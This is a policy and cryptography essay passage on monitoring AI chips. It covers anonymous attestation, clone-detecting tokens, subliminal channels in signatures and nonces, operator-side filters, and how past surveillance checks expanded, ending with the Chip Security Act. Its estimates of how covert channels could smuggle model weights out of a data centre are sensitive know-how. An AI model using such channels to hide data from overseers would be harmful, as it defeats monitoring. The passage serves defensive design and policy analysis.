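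A similar law for AI chips could make the log the operator's property and bar the chipmaker from reading it without permission. The rule for leased cars would be more useful to the operator's customers. If a hospital rented 100 chips for a month, that month's log would belong to the hospital, and the cloud company could not agree to open it on the hospital's behalf. The chips would need to encrypt each customer's entries with a different key, so that inspecting one customer's entries did not expose another's.

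None of this helps operators outside the United States much. The Fourth Amendment offers little protection to foreign companies abroad, and a foreign state would have to assume that the US government could read any of its logs that a US chipmaker held.

### Logs that outlast their purpose

An old log can reveal more as the software for analysing it improves. Petrie and Aarne suggest updating the software that looks for forbidden work and rerunning it on past logs to catch violations that earlier versions missed. They see this as a deterrent, because a cheat would have to fool the current version and every future one. But honest operators also could not be sure what future versions would reveal about their work. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used have been available on Nvidia's chips since the generation launched in 2016. An operator that stored them in 2020 to manage its electricity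 use may have kept a record of its training runs without realising it.

Other people can demand a log once it exists. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. A chip log could likewise become evidence in a patent dispute, a divorce between business partners or a criminal case, however narrow the rule that created it. A government could also seize the equipment in a data centre on its territory.

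Encrypting the log reduces the risk from theft. If the operator and the authority each held half of the key, a thief who broke into only one of them could not read the log. A court with power over both could still order them to decrypt it. A thief could also keep an encrypted copy for years in the hope that the key would leak.

Petrie and Aarne mention two ways to limit who reads a log and when. The log could stay on site unless there was an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or regulators could receive it only after a set delay. A one-year delay would protect a training method that rivals were likely to discover by then anyway, but it would not help a patient whose medical questions were still private, or an army that wanted to hide how many chips it had.

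Deleting the entries is more reliable, and a Merkle tree lets the operator do this without breaking the seal. The operator can erase entries A, B and D from the earlier example and keep only their hashes, and an inspector can still check C. The authority would need to set the deletion schedule, since an operator free to choose would delete incriminating entries first. For example, chips might keep detailed readings for 90 days and yes-or-no results for several years. An inspector who first suspected a violation after six months would then have only the yes-or-no result, and could not run a better test on the readings behind it.

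## Can a chip prove that it is intact and reveal nothing else?

An ordinary attestation identifies the chip, because the chip signs it with a key that no other chip has. Cryptographers have known since 2004 how to avoid this. But the operator also needs to know that the chip has not hidden anything else in the message, which is a separate, older problem.

### Signing as one of a group

Most PCs contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that can attest to the software the PC is running. Its designers first tried to protect owners' privacy with a go-between, which would check the module's permanent key and certify a temporary one. The go-between had to be available whenever a module needed a new certificate, and it could tell a verifier which module held a given temporary key.

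In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published a method that needs no go-between, called direct anonymous attestation (DAA). On an AI chip it would work like this:

1. The chip picks a secret number. It then uses its permanent key to show an issuer, probably the chipmaker, that it is genuine.
2. The issuer signs the secret number without seeing it. This signature is the chip's credential.
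3. The authority sends a nonce. The chip signs the nonce and its firmware fingerprint using the secret number, and adds a proof that it holds a credential for that number. The proof reveals neither the number nor the credential.
4. The authority checks the reply with the issuer's public key, which is the same for every chip. It learns that some genuine chip is running that firmware.

Nobody can trace the reply to a particular chip, even if the issuer and the authority pool their records. But the firmware fingerprint shows which version the chip runs, so the chip is hidden only among others running that version. That group might be 10,000 chips for a common version or three for an old one. The network address may still identify the operator.

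DAA can also make chosen messages linkable. The chip combines its secret number with a label, such as the verifier's name, to produce a pseudonym. Reusing a label gives the same pseudonym, while a new label gives one that looks unrelated. Casey, Chen and colleagues explain in a presentation on DAA that the host, the machine that contains the module, controls whether signatures can be linked. An AI chip's host belongs to the operator, so an authority that wanted to link messages would have to require a fixed label.

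### Why few people used it

DAA became an international standard, and the specifications for two generations of TPM included it. Intel developed a related scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) and later used it in SGX, its trusted execution environment. EPID also made it possible to block a compromised chip using one of the chip's signatures, even if nobody knew its secret number.

DAA was available but not much used. In *Is DAA (direct anonymous attestion) being used?*, the network engineer Radia Perlman (2016) wrote that none of the TPM uses Perlman knew of relied on DAA. People used TPMs mainly to encrypt disks and protect login keys, and neither task involves proving anything to a stranger.

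Intel then moved its server chips away from anonymous attestation. According to Intel, its third-generation Xeon Scalable processors support only attestation with ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The company closed its EPID service on 2 April 2025. In *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, Intel says that many products using the service were past their servicing dates and that it wanted to concentrate on newer ones.

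Data-centre customers also had reasons to prefer the replacement. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* recommends ECDSA to companies that want to run their own attestation service, work without an internet connection or "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted". A company checking its own servers usually wants to know which one has failed. Anonymity matters when an outsider does the checking, but until now few outsiders have had a reason to check data-centre chips. An authority that wanted anonymous attestation would therefore have to ask chipmakers for a feature that has largely disappeared from the market.

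### Tokens signed blind

A blind signature lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. This example uses RSA, a public-key system, with small numbers. All the arithmetic is modulo 33, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs by raising a number to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power.

1. The chip wants a signature on 5. It picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7.
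2. The issuer signs 7. The 7th power of 7 leaves 28.
3. The chip divides 28 by its random number, 2, and gets 14.
4. Anyone can now check that 14³ leaves 5, so 14 is a valid signature on 5.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28. When the chip later shows someone 5 and 14, the issuer cannot link them to the earlier request. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the issuer's private exponent.

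Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, uses tokens of this kind on the web. Someone who has shown that they are human receives a batch of tokens and uses one at each site that asks, instead of solving another puzzle. The site learns that the visitor passed a test, but not when or under what identity. The issuer or the site keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can use one twice.

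An AI chip could pass one identified attestation a month, receive 30 blind tokens, and submit one a day. The authority would then identify the chip 12 times a year instead of 365. But each token proves only that the chip was intact when it received the batch. If someone tampered with the chip on the second day and kept the remaining tokens, they could go on reporting it as intact for four weeks. Tokens therefore suit permissions better than integrity checks. For example, an operator could exchange one for a renewable licence without revealing which chip needed it.

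### One key, many chips

Anonymity makes copied keys much more dangerous. Suppose an attacker extracts the secret key from one chip and copies it to 1,000 others whose compute caps no longer work. Under ordinary attestation, the authority would receive 1,001 replies a day from the same identity. Under fully anonymous DAA, it couldn't tell those replies from the replies of 1,001 honest chips. The authority could reject the stolen key if somebody published it, but the attacker has no reason to publish it.

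Using the date as the DAA label would be a partial solution. Each chip would have a new, unrelated pseudonym every day, so the authority could detect two replies from the same key on the same day without tracking a chip from one day to the next. It would know that someone had copied a key, but not which chip the key came from.

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a method that can also identify the chip. Its examples are sensors in cars and licences for online games, where one dishonest participant could otherwise flood the system or share a licence with many people. A device receives a "dispenser" once, which can produce up to *n* anonymous tokens in each period. Nobody can link these tokens to each other or to the issuing of the dispenser. If the device and any copies of it together show more than *n* tokens in one period, at least one token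 must repeat, and the repetition reveals the device's identity.

Every token has a serial number and a tag. The device computes the serial number from a secret seed, the period and the token's place in the sequence, so a repeated token always has the same serial number. The tag mixes the device's identity with a mask, a secret value that changes with each token, and with a random challenge from the verifier. In simplified form:

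tag = identity + challenge × mask

Suppose each chip may reply once a day. Chip 42 has a mask of 17 on Monday.

- On Monday morning the authority sends the challenge 3. The chip replies with 42 + 3 × 17 = 93. The authority cannot work out the identity from this, because many combinations of identity and mask give 93.
- On Monday afternoon a copy of the chip receives the challenge 5. It has the same seed, and therefore the same mask, and replies with 42 + 5 × 17 = 127.
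- The serial numbers match, so the authority compares the tags. They differ by 34 and the challenges differ by 2, so the mask is 17. Subtracting 3 × 17 from 93 gives 42.
- If only one of them had replied on Monday, and the chip's mask on Tuesday was 8, a challenge of 4 would have given 42 + 4 × 8 = 74. The authority would then have two equations with three unknowns (the identity and two masks), and could not even tell that both replies came from the same chip.

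The real scheme multiplies powers of very large numbers instead of adding small ones, so nobody can find the identity by trial and error. Each reply also includes a proof that the chip computed its serial number and tag correctly, so a copy can't send a false tag.

With one token a day, a copied key is useful to only one chip at a time. A limit of two, to allow for a restart, could let a copied key serve two chips. The authority should therefore keep the limit low, but a low limit can also expose chips that follow the rules. A chip that lost power, and with it the record that it had already replied, would repeat a token and reveal its identity. Camenisch and colleagues offer a version that tolerates a fixed number of such repeats before it reveals the identity, but it needs more computation and storage. Chips and verifiers must also use the same date, so it's better not to run checks close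 to midnight.

A daily check takes little computation. Showing a token takes the device 35 exponentiations (raising large numbers to large powers), or 13 if it may show only one token per period. The best earlier method needed 1,417 exponentiations to reduce a cheat's chance of success to about one in a million (57 + 68*k* for a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ, with *k* = 20).

In one extension, the issuer can trace every token that an exposed chip has shown or will show. This tracing is reasonable for a cloned chip but harsh for an honest operator whose chip malfunctioned, so the rules would need to say who may start a trace and on what evidence.

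The scheme has other weaknesses as a tamper alarm. An attacker who moves a key to another device and stops the original from replying will never exceed the limit. If 9,990 of 10,000 chips reply, the authority knows that ten are missing but not which ten, so it has to ask the operator. With one token a day, each working key produces one serial number, so the authority also learns how many chips replied, which a military operator may consider its most important secret.

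### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. DAA and the dispenser scheme both contain small ones. More general proofs could hide the firmware version as well as the chip's identity. The authority would publish a list of approved firmware fingerprints, and the chip would prove that its own was on the list without revealing which one. A chip could also prove that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations without giving the total.

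Simpler methods can do some of this. *Convincing Without Revealing* (Debes, 2022) describes a protocol in which a TPM will use a certain key only while the machine's configuration matches an approved one. The verifier sends a nonce, and a valid signature on it with that key shows that the configuration is right without describing it. Somebody still has to know the configuration and approve it. In the thesis, a network manager does this, but an authority would want an approver that the operator did not control.

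The work needed to produce a proof depends on the size of the statement. Proving that one fingerprint is on a short list takes little work, but proving that a large computation ran correctly takes far more work than running it. Checking the finished proof is quick. In Debes's tests on small embedded programs, it took about 2 milliseconds, however long the program's record was.

Proving every step of a frontier training run would take far too much computation with current methods. In 2025 Qu, Sun and colleagues presented zkGPT, which can prove in under 25 seconds that one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was correct. A modern AI chip does the run itself in a fraction of a second. In October 2025 the company Brevis reported proving a typical block of transactions on the Ethereum network in about 7 seconds, using 64 high-end graphics cards. An ordinary computer can process such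 a block in less than a second. Both results were large improvements on earlier systems, but a much more practical approach is for the chip to count its own operations and then prove a short statement about the count.

But the proof depends on the chip's counter being accurate. If an attacker has altered a chip so that it records 10²⁵ operations after performing 10²⁷, the chip can still produce a valid proof that the recorded number is below the cap, because the mathematics guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the recorded data.

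Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, lists what users of today's TEEs must trust. They must trust that the design is secure, that the factory followed it, and that nobody learned the chip's root key during manufacture or can extract it afterwards. They must also trust that the chip doesn't leak secrets while it computes and that nobody can forge its attestations. A zero-knowledge proof that starts from a chip's own measurements depends on the same assumptions, except that it can tolerate some of the leaks. An authority that adopted such proofs would therefore still need the enclosure and the inspections.

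### Simmons and the missile silos

The other half of the problem is assuring the operator that a message contains only what it should. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, discovered how hard this is while studying arms control.

In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full (Simmons, 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*; see also ScienceBlogs, 2018, *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*). Trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying a dummy load, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Each silo would have a sealed unit with sensors and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When asked, the unit would report "missile" or "no missile" with a code that proved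 the answer was authentic. If more than 100 units reported a missile, the Soviets would know that the Americans had cheated.

Simmons realised that the authentication code could carry extra information. The Soviets had designed the module, so they could make it vary the code in a way that only they could read. The Americans would see a correct answer with a valid code, while the Soviets might also learn which silo had sent it. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, and even two bits would narrow the search to about 250.

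According to ScienceBlogs, the National Security Agency accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice, and the United States dropped the plan because of its cost. One reader objected that the arms treaty in the story did not limit Minuteman missiles in that way, and Simmons may have mixed up two types of missile, but the cryptographic result does not depend on those details.

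Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the idea with a single hidden bit. Suppose every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The country hosting the equipment decrypts the message, finds the text it expected and lets it through. The receiver also notes which form arrived, and reads one as 0 and the other as 1.

Digital signatures offer much more room for hidden messages. Many schemes use a fresh random number in every signature, so each message has an enormous number of valid signatures. Simmons showed that the signer can choose that number to carry a secret message, which anyone who shares the signing key can recover. In the two schemes he analysed, the open message took up a third of the transmitted data and authentication another third, which left a third free for hidden use. By 1998, a signer using the most popular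 schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature.

With AI chips, the operator is in the Americans' position, and whoever designed the chip or installed its keys is in the Soviets'. If 100,000 chips each sent one signed attestation a day with 200 hidden bits, 2.5 megabytes a day could leave the data centre unnoticed. Leaking a model with 140 gigabytes of weights at that rate would take more than 150 years, but 2.5 megabytes is enough for a long list of passwords or several novels' worth of users' conversations.

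### Two gigabytes a day

The off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 would send out much more random-looking data, because each of its thousands of security blocks needs a new nonce for every licence. Petrie estimates that the nonces come to about 10 kilobytes per renewal, and one calculation in the paper assumes two renewals a day. For 100,000 chips, that makes

10,000 bytes × 2 × 100,000 = 2,000,000,000 bytes,

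or 2 gigabytes a day.

Encrypted data also looks random, so the operator could not use a statistical test to tell whether those 2 gigabytes were genuine nonces or stolen secrets. At 2 gigabytes a day, the 140 gigabytes of weights could be smuggled out in 70 days. That rate is an upper limit because it assumes that someone had built every block to leak and that the blocks could reach the weights. The second assumption is plausible, since some of the blocks would route data around the chip. One of Petrie's goals is that nobody should be able to use the blocks to smuggle data out.

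Predictable counters would leave no room for hidden data. If the blocks use Petrie's alternative nonce, a block number plus a licence count, the operator can keep the same count, work out what each block should send, and stop any message that differs. For example, if block 7,001 has used 12 licences, it can make only one correct request.

The authority could even keep the count itself and sign the next licence without waiting for a request. The blocks would then not need to send anything, so the design could work behind a data diode. Restarts would complicate this, because a restarted block needs another licence at once. The authority would have to send spares in advance, and an operator could use them to keep running after the authority stopped renewing.

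Counters also have drawbacks. A block has to store its count when the power is off, and an attacker must not be able to turn the count back. Petrie suggests antifuses, tiny memory cells that the block can write once and never erase. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses in each block. Two licences a day would take 3,650, or 3.65 million for a chip with 1,000 blocks. Writing to an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, which Petrie identifies as a possible weakness.

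The larger cost is anonymity, because a counter identifies the chip every time.

### Letting the operator share in the randomness

A nonce can be both anonymous and free of hidden data if the operator helps to choose it. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, used this approach for signatures, and it could be adapted for Petrie's blocks. The operator would run a filter, a small computer between the chips and the outside world. With four-digit binary numbers in place of real 128-bit ones, the exchange would go as follows:

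1. The block picks a random number, 1011, and sends the filter a hash of it. The block can no longer change the number, but the filter cannot read it yet.
2. The filter picks its own random number, 0110, and sends it to the block.
3. The block reveals 1011, and the filter checks it against the hash.
4. Both compare the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result, 1101, is the nonce that goes to the authority.

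The block had to commit to its number before it received the filter's, and the filter had to choose its number before the block revealed its own. This stopped the block from steering the result towards a hidden message, and a dishonest operator from steering it towards an old nonce for which the operator already had a licence. Each block would need some extra circuitry, and every renewal would take more steps.

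Desmedt calls the filter an "active warden" because it changes messages as well as reading them. For one kind of authentication, the warden mixes its own random values into the sender's replies. This destroys anything hidden in the original random values, but the receiver can still confirm who sent the message. The warden has no signing key, so it cannot forge a message. In treaty monitoring, the host country could run it. The authority loses little by allowing this, because an operator that blocked messages would trigger the same alarm as a chip that had stopped replying.

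A sender can still get one bit past a filter by breaking off the exchange. Desmedt accepts this because the warden would notice. Timing is harder to control. A chip that could reply at any second within an hour would have 3,600 choices, enough to convey nearly 12 bits. The filter should therefore hold the replies and release them together at a fixed time and in a fixed order. Blocking physical signals, such as small changes in voltage, requires separate measures.

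### Signatures that leave no room

Attestations need signatures, which the operator has less control over. ECDSA normally uses a new random number for each signature. In the deterministic version, the chip calculates that number from the message and its private key, so signing the same message twice gives the same signature. The operator can test for this, but matching signatures do not prove that the chip calculated the number this way, because only someone with the private key can repeat the calculation.

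A scheme with only one valid signature for each message gives a firmer guarantee, because a valid signature cannot also carry hidden data. Some forms of RSA have this property. However, a chip that signs this way with its own key identifies itself with every message. DAA keeps the chip anonymous by using fresh random numbers, but a corrupt chip could choose those numbers to hide data. Cryptographers have since designed versions of DAA in which the host machine shares the work of signing, so that a corrupt security chip cannot mark its messages. These would suit an operator that controlled the host and did not trust the chip.

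Who knows the signing key also matters, because the hidden channels that can carry the most data only work if the receiver shares the key. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes seismic sensors designed to detect nuclear tests from inside another country. Each sensor would generate its own RSA key after both sides had sealed the device. This was meant to stop a country from disowning a message by claiming that a defector had leaked the key. If an AI chip did the same, and really generated its key at random, no chipmaker or authority would have a copy to read hidden messages with.

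To check that, someone has to look inside. The sensor designers proposed that one side build several devices and the other choose some to take apart. An operator could do the same with its chips. If 100 out of 10,000 contained a hidden function, dismantling 50 at random would give about a 39% chance of finding at least one, and dismantling 300 would give about a 95% chance. If every chip contained it, dismantling one would be enough, as long as the inspectors recognised the function.

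Inspectors need to compare the chip with its design, but chipmakers keep most of their designs secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in a separate block of the chip, so the maker could publish that block's design without revealing the rest. They warn that spreading the security circuits throughout the chip would make them harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. Petrie's thousands of blocks would be harder to audit for this reason, although they are small and most could share a published design. Bellemare would combine open designs with microscope images of finished chips to confirm that the factory had added nothing.

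### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A large quantum computer could break most of these methods by solving the mathematical problems they rely on. The first TPM version of DAA used RSA. *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation and a Concrete Scheme* (Brickell, Chen and Li, 2008) bases a later version on pairings, an operation on elliptic curves that allows smaller keys and signatures. The dispenser scheme depends on RSA and on assumptions related to Diffie–Hellman key exchange. A chip that stays in service for many years may still be in use when all of these schemes can be broken.

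| Method | What it rests on | What a large quantum computer could do |
|---|---|---|
| DAA and EPID | RSA or pairings | Forge replies and work out which chips sent old ones |
| Blind tokens | RSA or elliptic curves | Forge tokens, but not link old ones to their requests |
| Dispenser with a limit per period | RSA and Diffie–Hellman assumptions | Forge replies and work out which chips sent old ones |
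| One valid signature per message | RSA, in the forms described here | Forge signatures |
| Nonce chosen jointly with the operator | A hash function | Very little, if the hash is long enough |
| Counter as nonce | No mathematical assumption | Nothing, though it could forge an ECDSA licence |

The risk to old messages matters most for privacy. An authority could store anonymous replies today and identify the chips once it had a suitable computer, which would reveal years of their outages and moves. Blind tokens are safer in this respect because a random number hides each request, so any request could match any token and no computer, however powerful, could tell which one it matches.

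Post-quantum replacements for ordinary signatures are ready, but those for anonymous signatures are less mature. NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common form of ECDSA. ML-DSA allows many valid signatures for each message, and although a chip can sign deterministically, an outsider cannot check that it did. Switching from RSA, which can give each message a single valid signature, would therefore let a chip hide data in its choice of signature. Researchers have built forms of DAA on lattice problems, like ML-DSA, but their messages are much larger. A chip that replies once a day can easily send them, though the extra random-looking data gives it more room to hide information.

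Signatures built only from hash functions may be a better choice for attestation. Some types contain one freely chosen random value, which a public rule could fix in advance. That would leave almost no room for hidden data, though the signatures would still identify the chip. Each key can sign only a limited number of messages, but such keys can easily provide the 3,650 signatures needed for two messages a day over five years.

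Petrie recommends that some security blocks use quantum-resistant algorithms and that some, ideally, use no cryptography. A block without cryptography shares a long list of secret bits with the authority, and its nonce specifies which of those bits a licence must contain. This protects the lock against quantum computers. But the nonce is still random, so the operator would need the filter even more if the chip combined several kinds of block.

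## Do limited checks grow into wider monitoring?

Cryptography can control what a chip's messages contain, but it cannot stop a government from later demanding different messages. Opponents of hybrids often object less to the first check than to what they expect to follow it. Companies and governments have put narrow checks into telephones, processors and browsers. Some grew, some disappeared after protests, and one was changed to disclose less.

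### Checks that met resistance

The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls but let the US government recover the key. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it only to investigators with legal authority. Each call also carried the chip's serial number, so police equipment could identify the device on the line without either half of the key.

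Critics had good reason to fear that the voluntary Clipper chip would become compulsory. In 1993 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Justice Department had argued in a briefing paper to the White House that such schemes would work only if the law required approved encryption in every product. The campaign group EPIC obtained the paper two years later. By then the researcher Matt Blaze had shown that people could use Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access. Few buyers outside government wanted phones with the chip, and officials gave up on it within about three years.

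In January 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processor would have a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel expected online shops to use it to recognise customers, and companies to use it to track their computers. The number contained no information about the owner, but it never changed, so two websites that read it could have pooled what they knew about the same machine. Privacy groups called for a boycott. Intel promised to disable the number by default, but the German magazine *c't* reported that software could switch it back on without the owner noticing. In April 2000 Intel said its next generation of processors would not have the number.

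Intel brought back a similar factory-set number in its Xeon server processors in about 2013, and fewer people in that market objected. Only privileged software can read the number, and the owner can leave it off. It was also useful to the customers it identified, because companies that run thousands of servers want to know which part has failed. AI chips are sold to the same kind of customer, and the device keys that Nvidia fuses into its chips have caused no comparable protest.

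Apple's August 2021 plan to detect child abuse images on iPhones is the closest precedent for a chip that applies a rule itself and reports only violations. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would have compared it with a list of fingerprints of known images and attached an encrypted result. Apple could have decrypted the results only after about 30 photos matched. Its staff would then have reviewed them and reported the account if the matches were real. Apple would have used a fingerprint only if child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied it, so that no single government could add other pictures.

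Apple would have learned almost nothing about people below the threshold. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), security researchers Abelson, Anderson and colleagues focused on what could happen to the list of image fingerprints. The phone cannot distinguish an illegal image's fingerprint from a political poster's, so only policy would have limited the scan to illegal images. The phone's owner could not have checked what was on the list. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted the matching program from Apple's software and found unrelated images with the same fingerprint.

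Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 it made its critics' argument in a letter to a campaign group, warning that scanning for one kind of content opens the door to bulk surveillance. But demand for scanning continued, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets a regulator require similar technology in private messaging. Ministers said the regulator would not use this power until the technology was feasible.

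A compute cap shares some of this weakness. An authority could lower it from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴ by changing one number, as easily as someone could have added a fingerprint to Apple's list. But a chip that can only count operations could not be used to detect models trained on a particular subject. The flexHEG guarantee processor might allow this, because it can read all the data that passes through it and accept new rules.

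Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal, which became widely known in July 2023, would have added a form of attestation to browsers. Websites could have asked for a signed statement that a visitor's device and browser were genuine, to help detect bots and fraud. Google's engineers wanted to leave out anything that identified the device. Mozilla, Brave and digital-rights groups objected that a few large companies would end up deciding which browsers could use the web. That November, Google replaced the proposal with a narrower one for media inside Android apps.

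The engineers had also considered making browsers ignore a small random share of requests, so that no website could realistically turn away visitors who sent no statement. This could work for AI chips. Suppose each chip ignored 5% of its daily checks at random, and the authority investigated only after five misses in a row. The chance that an intact chip would miss five particular checks is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. The authority would find it hard to tell short outages from deliberate silence, but would notice within five days if a chip stopped replying altogether. However, the authority would have to agree to this system and could change its mind later.

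### A check that came to disclose less

Websites prove their identity with certificates, as Nvidia's chips do, and browsers need to know if an issuer has revoked one. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asked the issuer about a site's certificate while opening the site. Each request covered only one certificate, and nobody had set out to monitor people's browsing, but the issuer could see which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting, and when.

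In 2012 Google's Chrome stopped checking with issuers whether most certificates had been revoked, and began to rely on a short list of revoked certificates that Google sent to every copy of the browser. Mozilla later found a way to compress a nearly complete list into a small download, and switched it on in the desktop version of Firefox in 2025. The browser searches its own copy of the list, so the issuer doesn't learn which site the person is visiting.

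Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that issues certificates for hundreds of millions of websites, closed its OCSP service in August 2025. It had not kept records of the queries, but pointed out that a government could legally compel an issuer to collect them. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year. Let's Encrypt has since introduced certificates that last only about six days, so revoking them hardly matters.

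Downloaded lists of revoked certificates would suit AI chips. Nvidia's local verifier still checks certificates with Nvidia one at a time, so Nvidia can regularly see which chips an operator is checking. If Nvidia had sold 10 million chips and revoked one certificate in every thousand, the list would contain 10,000 serial numbers. At 20 bytes each, the list would be 200 kilobytes, and an operator could download it once a day for a whole data centre.

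Short-lived certificates would suit AI chips less well than websites. A website's server renews its certificate, so the issuer learns nothing about the site's visitors. If each AI chip had to renew its own certificate every six days, the issuer would learn which chips were in service, as it does with individual licences.

The change to OCSP was also unusually easy to make. Many browsers ignored a missing answer, so the online check provided little security, and issuers saved money by ending it. But an authority that stops identifying individual chips loses abilities it may want, such as finding a chip that someone has opened.

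### Checks that grew

In 2004 the British telecoms company BT built a filter, Cleanfeed, to block web pages containing child abuse images. Few people objected to this. In 2011 film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same system against a site that helped people find pirated films, and the court agreed, partly because BT already had the technology and could use it at little cost. In 2014 the court ordered internet providers to block sites selling counterfeit luxury goods too. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) explains that people who would have rejected the second step on its own may accept it once most of the equipment has already been bought for the first.

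American wiretapping law also expanded. A 1994 law, CALEA, required telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order could listen to calls. Congress exempted internet services, but in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision a year later. In 2024 US newspapers reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into telecoms companies and reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

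Measures against counterfeit money show how much the design matters. Since 2004 Adobe's Photoshop has blocked users from opening detailed images of many banknotes, using software that a group of central banks supplied. Photoshop applies the rule locally and reports nothing, and more than 20 years later the rule still seems to cover only banknotes. Many colour laser printers instead print tiny yellow dots on every page. The dots encode the printer's serial number and often the time of printing, so they can identify the source of any document. In 2017, after a news site published a leaked National Security Agency report, outsiders used the dots to work out when someone had printed it.

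### How AI chips differ

A tracking rule for AI chips is unlikely to cause a consumer boycott. The disputes over Apple and Intel involved personal information and devices that millions of people owned. AI chips belong to companies and governments, whose customers may never know which chips process their data.

Competition also protected browser users, because Google could not easily impose its attestation scheme while Mozilla and others refused to support it. Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives, and demand exceeds supply, so an operator that dislikes a condition may have to accept it or do without the chips.

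The independent researchers who tested Apple's matching program needed only a copy of software already on people's devices. Researchers can rent an AI chip, but the cloud company controls the firmware, and chipmakers publish little of it.

On the other hand, foreign governments buy AI chips or influence those who do, and they can object more forcefully than a privacy group. A rule that makes American chips look like a security risk could cost Nvidia a whole country's business.

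### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have concentrated on smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every exported AI chip.

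Within a year of the bill becoming law, Commerce would also have had to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The study could serve any national security or foreign policy objective that the Commerce Secretary considered appropriate, and Commerce would have had to require whatever mechanisms it approved. The bill therefore provided a way for location checks to grow into monitoring of the work done on the chips.

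Later versions of the Chip Security Act were narrower. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives let companies rely on audits or formal statements instead of electronic checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. That version allowed periodic on-site audits, location checks based on signal delay and other methods, and gave Commerce a year to bring in the first requirements. Rehman notes that Commerce would also no longer have to require later mechanisms, though it could.

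Huizenga submitted another version in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It differs from the original in several ways that affect privacy.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on the chip | Any approved way to show that nobody has diverted the chip, including audits |
| Checks on the work | Commerce must study them | No mention, though Commerce may study "any other method" against unauthorised use |
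| Later mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Record of each chip's location and user | Optional, with information from licence holders | Optional, with information from anyone involved in making, selling, guarding or exporting the chip |
| Privacy | Commerce must "prioritize confidentiality" in later mechanisms | Commerce must prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks in later mechanisms |
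| Chips inside the United States | Covers exports and transfers abroad | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to cover them |

Revisions to the Chip Security Act narrowed what it could require of a chip but let it require more companies to supply information. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, notes that the committee's version would also apply to companies that need no export licence.

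The June text limits monitoring less than it appears to. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a mechanism that stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or hardware changes for location checks, but it does not forbid them either, and it leaves Commerce's other export powers intact. It applies the confidentiality provisions of a 2018 export-control law, which mainly protect company information from public release. The section sets no date for deleting the location record and has no expiry date.

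Regulators may also have fewer mechanisms to choose from in practice. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that of the five kinds of location check the centre had reviewed, only physical inspections and signal-delay checks were good enough at present. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. Regulators therefore have a financial reason to prefer signal-delay checks, which are automated. These are also much cheaper to extend, because checking a chip every day instead of every month takes some extra network traffic, while daily inspections would take many more inspectors.

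The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private that the company could of course do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Even if the industry's objection was sincere, technical obstacles would protect people from tracking only until engineers overcame them.

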